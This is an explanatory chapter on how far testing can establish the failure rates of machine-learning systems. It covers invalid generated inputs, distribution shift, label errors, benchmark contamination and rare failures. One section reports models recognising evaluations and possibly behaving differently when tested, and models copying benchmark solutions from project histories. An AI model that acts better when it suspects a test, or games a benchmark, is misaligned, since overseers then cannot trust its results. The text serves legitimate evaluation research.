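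None of these criteria justifies a stopping point, because none comes with an argument that links a level of coverage to a failure rate. Li and colleagues had already given reason to doubt the obvious argument, that inputs in the same covered region pass or fail together. A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below 1% still needs about 300 passing tests drawn from real use, whatever their coverage.

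Coverage can still help the tester notice what those 300 tests leave out. Suppose the training images often drive a group of units into the top section of their range, but none of the 300 test images does. The tester can look at the training images that do this and may find that they show signs lit by headlights. Adding a few such images takes little work and may reveal new failures. Since the tester chose them on purpose, they belong in the search for failures and not in the random sample that supports the 1% claim.

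## Whether the tests match real use and are marked correctly

A confidence bound depends on which inputs the tester sampled and how the oracle marked the results. If the system later receives different inputs, or some of the marks are wrong, the true failure rate can be far above the bound, however many tests passed.

Sampling evenly from all possible inputs doesn't solve this, because almost every possible image is noise. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the digits in the standard MNIST collection. A tester who drew a million of them at random would almost certainly get no readable digits.

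### Generated inputs that are not valid

A function that computes square roots can check for a negative number and report an error, but a network that names animals has no such check and names an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the input domain. The input need not look realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog is still recognisably a dog. It can also be rare, like an upside-down stop sign.

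Programs that generate tests often don't check whether the tests are valid inputs. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined three such programs, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which alter images to raise neuron coverage and cause mistakes. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder on the same images as the network under test, so that it gave a high probability to similar images and a low one to others. They treated tests below a cut-off probability as invalid. For digits, they set the cut-off using pictures of clothes as examples of images to reject. On average, 42% of the generated tests fell below the cut-off, including every test from DeepConcolic.

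Images rejected as invalid also raised coverage. On the smallest digit network, adding DeepXplore's invalid images to its valid ones increased neuron coverage from 69% to 81%. In 72% of all comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones, though a third of those comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests.

As a remedy, Dola and colleagues changed what the generator tries to maximise to

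original objective + λ · p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the autoencoder gives to image x, and λ sets how much this counts. With this change, DeepXplore produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid pictures of house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

Riccio and Tonella paid 220 people to judge images from five generators, with two people per image, and left out the images on which the two disagreed. People accepted all of DLFuzz's digits and 81% of DeepXplore's, while Dola and colleagues' autoencoder accepted 37% and 35%. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so the autoencoder rejected digits with slightly grey backgrounds. The 42% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of tests that were unreadable. On large photographs the autoencoder made the opposite error, accepting every image from a generator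 called Sinvad, including some that people saw as an incoherent jumble.

A readable image can still be a bad test if altering it has changed what it shows. The generators keep the original label for each altered image and count any other answer as a failure, so if a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network correctly answers 1, the generator records a failure. People found that on average only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit, and only 9% of those from Sinvad did.

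Newer image generators have the same problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human judges and included diffusion models, the technology behind many popular image generators. The table shows what happened to 100 images from one such model at each step of the run with the smaller alterations.

| | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Starting images | 100 | 100 |
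| Classified correctly before alteration | 95 | 73 |
| Classifier's answer changed by alteration | 66 | 71 |
| Valid according to both judges | 26 | 70 |
| Still showing the original subject | 15 | 65 |

For house numbers, no generator did better than 15. More than three-quarters of the apparent failures were therefore useless or doubtful, while for pizza nearly all were genuine. A tester can't know in advance how many failures will be genuine, so somebody has to look at the images. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, researchers commonly inspect them by hand and also use automatic measures such as similarity to the original.

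### When use changes

A sample taken from real use describes use at the time it was taken. For example, road-sign images sampled in summer would include a much smaller share of dark scenes than the cars would encounter in winter.

| Kind of image | Share in summer | Share in winter | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 81% | 0.1% |
| Rain | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Night | 1% | 10% | 20% |
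| **All images** | | | **0.38% in summer, 2.2% in winter** |

The same classifier does as well on each kind of image as before, yet it fails almost six times as often. A tester who saw 300 summer images pass could correctly report a failure rate of at most 0.99%. By winter the true rate is more than twice that limit. On winter images, the classifier would pass 300 random tests in a row only about once in 700 attempts.

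There is a limit to the damage if the tester knows how much use has changed. Let pi be the old share of each kind of input and qi the new one, and let

d = ½ · Σ |qi − pi|

be the total share that has moved. If inputs within each kind stay the same, the overall failure rate can't change by more than d. Here d is 9 percentage points, and the actual rise is 1.8 points, because the classifier is wrong on only a fifth of the night images.

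A tester who kept the results for each kind of image can get a better estimate without labelling any new images. The earlier sample had 0 failures in 206 clear-day images, 1 in 65 rain images and 6 in 29 night images. Weighting these failure rates by the winter shares gives an overall rate of 2.2%. The standard error is about 0.8 points, since most of the estimate now depends on the 29 night images. The estimate also assumes that winter nights are no harder than summer nights, which would be false if there were snow on the signs. Counting night images in the cars' logs requires no sign labels, so the tester can at least notice that the shares have changed.

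Real changes in data are seldom tidy, and some are unintended. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two widely used photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one.

Wan and Wang's altered pictures and questions showed that more recent models are also sensitive to such changes. Programming models showed a much larger drop in 2025. The best of them solved over 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 23.3% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, which are longer and more realistic. Eight months later the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The SWE-Bench Pro tasks were harder, so the drop doesn't measure only the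 effect of a change in use. Some of them were also impossible to mark fairly.

### Wrong marks

OpenAI published that audit in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Only the suspicious tasks got this closer review, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks.

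Some tests require details the task never mentions, so they fail correct programs. Others hardly check the requested feature, so they pass incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with a score of 80.3% must have passed some of them, because the sound tasks make up only 70%. It may have passed because a test was lenient, or because it guessed or had memorized the missing detail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit in which one programmer judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some required the exact name the original programmer had given to a piece of code.

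Tests written by experts can still contain such errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed. In the hardest tier, 19 of 50 were affected. If all these errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

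Much smaller error rates matter when failures are rare. Let a be the share of right answers that the oracle marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The recorded failure rate is then

r = θ(1 − b) + (1 − θ)a.

The road-sign classifier fails on 0.1% of clear-day images. Suppose the people who label those images make mistakes on 1% of them, so that a and b are both 0.01. The recorded failure rate would then be about 1.1%, eleven times the true one. In 10,000 tests, the tester would see about 110 failures, of which about 100 would be labelling mistakes.

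Subtracting the expected 100 mistakes is risky because it requires knowing the labellers' error rate very precisely. If that rate were 0.9%, the 110 recorded failures would imply a true failure rate of 0.2%, while at 1.1% they would imply that the classifier never fails. Running more tests doesn't narrow this range.

Looking again at the 110 recorded failures is much better. At a minute each, this takes under two hours and leaves about ten real ones. It doesn't catch a wrong label that happens to match a wrong answer, because the tester records a pass and has no reason to look again. With forty signs to choose from, such matches would be rare if people and the classifier made unrelated mistakes. But both may read the same faded 80 as a 60. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure. The tester can then say only that

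θ ≤ r + e,

where e is the share of inputs with a wrong label. With e at 1%, even a million tests without a recorded failure can't support a claim of 0.1%. The tester also has to check a random sample of the passes, using more careful labellers. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the passes are false, they would have to recheck about 3,000 and find no mistake.

### Checking answers against each other

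Sometimes nobody knows the right answer to a test, or finding it takes too much work. Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks whether several of a system's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but if there are no one-way streets, its length must be the same in both directions. If a route planner gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong.

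For the road-sign classifier f, a tester might require

f(T(x)) = f(x),

where T adds a little artificial fog to image x. The invariance and directional tests in CheckList, the grid for testing language systems described earlier, are also metamorphic. Neither needs a label, so a tester can run them by the million.

If the classifier gives different answers for an image and its foggy version, the relation is broken and at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the answers differ for a share v of the pairs, the failure rates on the original and foggy images must add up to at least v. For example, if they differ in 400 of 10,000 pairs, the two rates add up to at least 4%, so the classifier fails on at least 2% of the original images or at least 2% of the foggy ones.

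Metamorphic tests give no corresponding upper limit. A classifier that calls every image a stop sign gives the same answer with and without fog, so it passes every such test. More realistic classifiers can also be consistently wrong, for instance about a sign that was missing from the training data. Metamorphic testing can find failures with little effort, but it can't replace the labelled sample used to calculate a confidence bound.

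The relation also has to be true. Thick fog can hide a sign completely, and mirroring an image turns "turn left" into "turn right". In Riccio and Tonella's results, 99% of DLFuzz's valid digits kept their label, but only 50% of its valid house numbers did, even though DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly. The house-number pictures are small and blurred, so people may have had trouble with some of the originals too. Whenever the right answer has changed, the test marks a correct classifier wrong, and the arithmetic of labelling mistakes applies here too.

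### Tests that have shaped the system

The bounds assume that the choice of test inputs does not affect the system. This is false if the developers trained it on the test items. Suppose a model fails on 40% of a certain kind of question but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark of such questions. It then fails on only 28% of the benchmark. A longer benchmark from the same source would make this wrong figure more precise.

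In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark, and tested a range of language models on both sets. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. The strongest models showed little sign of it.

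Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble, since their tasks come from public code. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The July audit withdrew the recommendation. Models can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

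Developers can fit a system to a test set without training on it, simply by keeping whichever version scores best. Suppose they have 100 versions of the road-sign classifier and release one that passes all 300 tests. As with separate bounds for many categories, each version's bound then needs a smaller chance of error, here 0.05% instead of 5%. This raises the bound from 0.99% to

1 − 0.0005^(1/300) = 2.5%.

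This correction works if the versions existed before the tests. If the developers also study the failing images and adjust the next version to suit them, the correction is no longer enough, and they need a fresh test set for the final check.

The effect of reusing a test set varies in practice. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years, and these classifiers were less accurate on new test sets built by Recht and colleagues. Tuning accounted for little of the drop, and slightly harder images were a better explanation. The classifiers that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, which would be unlikely if they owed their lead to tuning.

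Choosing the best of several private versions can inflate the reported score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions get scores that differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

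### Models that recognise a test

A road-sign classifier has no idea whether an image comes from a car or a tester. A language model may pick up the difference, and it may then behave differently. Suppose it takes a share s of the tests for tests, and a share t of real inputs for tests. Let θr be its failure rate when it thinks it is being tested and θu its failure rate otherwise. The tester measures

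s · θr + (1 − s) · θu,

while users experience

t · θr + (1 − t) · θu.

If a model recognises 80% of the tests and mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests, its measured failure rate can be far too low. If it fails on 1% of inputs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does, the tester measures a failure rate of 0.2% while users experience 0.95%. If it recognises every test, the results contain no information about how often it fails when it doesn't suspect one. The problem disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use.

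Some models have remarked more often on being tested as their training progressed. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two pairs of figures come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. Both are likely to understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

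Newer models don't always bring up the possibility of a test more often than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute put models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, where they could sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, report that Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that suspicion of a test makes this result harder to interpret.

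Souly and colleagues also studied how models recognise tests. They took records of their own staff's programming sessions with an AI assistant and repeated the same tasks in a simulation. They then showed models one record of each kind and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and most did worse than guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, even in the same simulated setting, so models probably recognised them by their unusual tasks. A model might be just as likely to judge such a task to be a test if a real user gave it. In that case s and t are equal for such tasks, and the test still represents real use.

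Li and colleagues got higher scores from a broader comparison. They gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The models' AUC for ranking test records above real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of the three companies whose closed models they tested, the newest model scored highest.

The material probably explains part of the difference from the British results. Many of the test records were short exam-like questions, while much of the real use was programming, so a model could score well by recognising exam questions. The real records also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Which model had written a real record accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. Finally, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows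 what a model can recognise when prompted, but a model may not consider the question at all during an ordinary task.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. This is a metamorphic test, since the added sentence should make no difference. The sentence greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. But being told about a test may have a stronger effect than suspecting one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting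 differently, though it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model.

Searching a model's answers for remarks about testing is not enough to tell whether it treated the prompts as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of six open-weight models. The classifier distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. A tester who sets aside the answers that mention a test may therefore still keep many in which the model treated the prompt as a test.

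Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how easily a model can recognise each test as a test, alongside the results. Readers can then judge how far to trust a good score, although nobody yet has a reliable way to correct the score for this recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator recently declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

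## Failures too rare to appear in tests

Ordinary testing can show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand, because that takes only about 3,000 passing tests. Some systems need far lower rates. The most often quoted requirement for critical computers on civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is close to 3/n, so a tester would have to run a single computer for about 3 × 10^9 hours, or some 342,000 years, without a failure.

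The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Low failure rates also matter for products with many users. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million and handles a million requests a day will give about one dangerous answer every day.

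### Why longer testing is not enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would fail once every 10^10 hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

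Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. Let K be the number of inputs per hour in use, t the length of the flight in hours, R the time per test and P the permitted probability of failure. The expected time until the first failure is then about

R · K · t / P.

The table shows Butler and Finelli's results for tests that take a tenth of a second each.

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
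|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |

A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, so it belongs in the first row. Systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, so the figures in the lower rows are optimistic.

Modern computers can run an image classifier much faster than this. If a car's camera takes ten pictures a second, 3 × 10^9 hours of driving produce about 10^14 pictures. A data centre that processed a million pictures a second would finish in three and a half years. But nobody could collect that many independent pictures, or label them. A machine judge would not solve the labelling problem, because even one false alarm per million pictures would produce 100 million false alarms.

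Testers use reliability growth models to try to learn more from each failure. Programmers fix every bug as it appears, and the tester extrapolates from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

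Common bugs appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the tester needs another long run without failures to rule that out.

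### How little a clean record adds

Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident someone should be in a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They started from near-complete ignorance, treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the system runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t₀ hours without failure is one-half. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, it has even odds of lasting another thousand. To establish even odds of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have to run the system for a billion hours without seeing one.

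An observer who starts with a better opinion of the system can conclude more, but most of the conclusion then comes from that opinion. Suppose the observer wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 45.8%. A test with no failures raises this to 50%.

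Strong initial beliefs need their own evidence, and the usual sources, such as the development method's record, are weak. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short. Even this figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and somebody has confirmed the earlier systems were reliable enough.

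Another approach is to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by voting. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million. Experiments have found much smaller gains, partly because some inputs are harder for every version. Suppose all the failures fall among the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version independently fails a tenth of the time. Each still fails on one input in a thousand overall, but both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate if failures were independent across all inputs. Neural networks can have this problem too. Ma and colleagues' two digit-recognition networks, for example, had overlapping failures.

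A mathematical proof avoids sampling, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if a system did achieve very high reliability, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. The aviation standard they discuss therefore set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good practice instead. British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant designed within that limit needs other protection as well, but about 30,000 passing tests can support the target for its software.

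### Driverless cars

A driverless car has a less extreme target, because human drivers have fatal crashes often enough for the rate to be measured. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

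A record with no deaths is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20% either way, a tester must observe about 96 deaths. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Safer cars need even more miles because they cause fewer deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can give useful evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show, before release, that a developer's cars would kill fewer people than human drivers would.

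By the end of June 2026, the taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same streets, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Three crashes over that distance give a 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate of 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21.

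The result for deaths alone is much less certain. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately. Even if none of the three crashes had killed anyone, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in 2013. To bring the bound below that human rate, Waymo would need 435 million miles with one fatal crash, or 711 million with three. It added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 8.8 billion in a little over 40 years.

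These miles also came from many versions of the software, while the bound assumes that the system stays the same. Most of the evidence was collected after the cars had begun carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock's argument implied it would be. Waymo calls the data a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether to release new software.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that, to make the comparison fair, the researchers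 had to judge which crashes in the federal reports a person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes qualified. The results varied from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures show what happens when its cars replace average driving, but not how they compare with an attentive person in a new car, or how they would do in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo operates.

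### Starting from a modest belief

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, a distribution that gives the probability of every possible failure rate before testing. Few people have beliefs that detailed. In 2011 Peter Bishop and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief. An engineer might say, "I am 70% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%." Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

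Let c be the engineer's confidence that the failure rate θ is at most ε. The tester wants to claim that θ is at most p, a less demanding limit than ε. In the worst prior, all the favourable probability c lies exactly at ε, because a system with a lower rate would be more likely to pass the tests. The remaining probability, 1 − c, lies just above p. There the claim is false, but the system is as likely to pass as it can be while the claim is false. After n passing tests, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

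c(1 − ε)^n / [c(1 − ε)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the tester wants to be 95% sure that θ is at most 0.1%, and the engineer's belief is about a rate of 0.01%. The table shows how many tests the system must pass. The last column gives the chance that a system with a failure rate exactly at the 0.1% limit would pass them all.

| Confidence before testing | Passing tests needed | Chance that a system at the limit passes |
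|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 4% |
| 70% | 2,329 | 10% |
| 90% | 830 | 44% |

The ordinary confidence bound requires 2,995 passing tests and no prior belief. The conservative method therefore doesn't help an engineer whose prior belief is 50%, but an engineer whose prior belief is 90% needs fewer than a third as many tests with it.

Critics can object that the claim then depends mainly on the prior, and the last column supports this objection. If the engineer's 90% is wrong, 830 tests give little protection, since a system at the limit passes them almost half the time. A defender can reply that the method at least makes the belief behind the claim explicit, so other people can ask for evidence for the 90% or recalculate with 70%. This is easier than arguing about the shape of a whole distribution, though it doesn't make the evidence any better.

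One version of the method starts from a probability that the program has no faults. If that probability is 90%, then after any period without failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is at least 97%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. Such a belief may be reasonable for a short program that someone has proved correct, but not for a neural network, which almost certainly fails on some inputs. Its developers can only argue that its failure rate is low.

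A strong prior belief doesn't make the airliner requirement testable either. With a 90% prior probability of perfection, 95% confidence in a rate below 10^−9 per hour still takes about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years on one machine. The reduction in testing matters more for cars. If someone has good reason to be 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, 76 million miles without a death are enough, instead of the 275 million needed without that prior belief.

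### Estimating what the tests have not reached

Ecologists have long used the species they catch to estimate how many they have missed. In 2018 Marcel Böhme applied their methods to software in a framework called STADS ("software testing as species discovery"). Each test is a catch, and each kind of behaviour, such as a route through the code, is a species. A tester who keeps seeing new behaviours has probably missed many others.

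The main estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once in n tests, the probability that the next test shows a new one is about

f₁ / n.

To see why, let pᵢ be the probability of species i. It stays unseen in n tests with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected total probability of the unseen species is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected total probability of the species unseen after n − 1 tests.

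Suppose a tester sorts 300 random road-sign images by weather, light and the other categories, and 12 combinations occur only once. Then about 12/300, or 4%, of the images in use belong to combinations missing from the sample, and the tester can expect to see a new combination after about 25 more images. If eight combinations occurred exactly twice, another ecological formula, f₁²/(2f₂) = 12²/(2 × 8), gives an estimate of at least nine unseen combinations. These estimates don't require sign labels, but somebody has to record the conditions in each image.

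The 4% isn't a failure rate, because the classifier may handle every missing combination correctly, and it can fail on kinds of images the tester has already seen. For example, night images may appear three times in the sample and still have a failure rate of 20%.

The two quantities are connected if the tester counts every kind of failure as a separate species. As long as no test has failed, the next failure would be a new species, so the failure rate can't exceed the probability of discovering one. But the estimate of 4% is weaker than the 1% bound that the same 300 passing tests give directly. Whenever more than three species have appeared exactly once, f₁/n is larger than 3/n. The estimate f₁/n is also not a bound, and it falls to zero if every species seen so far has appeared at least twice.

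Species estimates are therefore more useful for deciding whether further testing will reveal anything new. The tests must still come from a fixed distribution. Coverage-guided test generators change the distribution as they run, and Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that this biases the estimate.

### Reaching small probabilities with fewer samples

A tester who knows where failures are likely can use importance sampling, which draws risky inputs more often and gives each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose extreme glare affects one road image in 100,000, and the classifier fails on a tenth of those. Glare then causes one failure per million images. With 1,000 glare images, the tester would see about 100 failures and could estimate the glare failure rate with a standard error of about 10%. Random sampling would need over 100 million images for the same precision. But the result covers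 only glare, and a cause the tester hasn't thought of could be far more common.

Multilevel splitting doesn't need the tester to know the dangerous inputs beforehand, only a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure. For a classifier, this could be the score of the best wrong answer minus the score of the right one, which is above zero when the classifier fails. The tester runs random inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and makes small changes to them to produce a new set that scores at least as high. Repeating this moves the samples towards failure in steps. The probability of failure is the product

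P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · P(level 3 | level 2) · …

If each of six steps keeps a tenth of the inputs, the tester can estimate a failure probability of one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per step, this takes about 6,000 runs, and the standard error is about 23% of the estimate if the samples are independent. Random sampling would need over 18 million runs to get the same standard error. In practice the error is larger, because each sample comes from altering an earlier one and so the samples aren't fully independent.

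Stefan Webb and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks in 2019 to estimate how often random changes to an input cause a failure. The method works if scores rise gradually on the way to a failure. It can easily miss an isolated group of failures among inputs with very low scores, because the tester discards those inputs in the first step.

Quantitative robustness concerns a similar question, namely what share of the small changes to an input alter the network's answer. The tester can draw changes at random and use a Chernoff bound, which limits how far the observed share is likely to be from the true one. In a common form, the error is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

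ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

Estimating a share of inputs to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples, regardless of the network's size, and none needs a new label. But reducing the error to 0.01 percentage points takes 184 million samples, so this method is poorly suited to very small shares. In 2021, Teodora Baluta and colleagues reduced the number of samples by testing easier claims first and stopping as soon as the answer was clear.

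A low failure rate doesn't protect a system against someone who searches for failures. Ma and colleagues used a solver to find failures near digits for which 10,000 random changes had caused none. That many random changes without a failure gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of such changes cause one.

### Rare outputs of language models

A tester can often calculate the probability of a rare output from a language model without waiting for it to occur. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model would produce it only once in a billion attempts. Erik Jones and colleagues used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability, and use the highest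 values in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest among many more.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues give each query the score −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score increases. They fit a line to the highest scores in the sample and extend it to higher ones.

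As an invented example, using two points in place of a fitted line, suppose that the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 10^−6 and the tenth highest is 10^−9. Making the share of queries ten times smaller then divides the exponent by 1.5, since 9/6 = 1.5. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of 10^−4, and the worst of a million about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. The 1,000 tests would probably not have shown the behaviour, yet one user in a million would have a real chance of seeing it.

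The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the sample. If the tenth-highest probability were 10^−8 instead of 10^−9, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.3%. Jones and colleagues report that their method could predict the appearance of several unwanted behaviours, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But they list uncertainty estimates for each forecast as a future improvement, so a developer would not know how far to trust any one forecast.

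They also assume that the test queries resemble the ones users send and reach far enough into the tail for the line to hold. They suggest taking queries from earlier use or a small trial release. Testers can instead search directly for queries that cause the behaviour, but a search can find some that no user would send and miss others that users do send.

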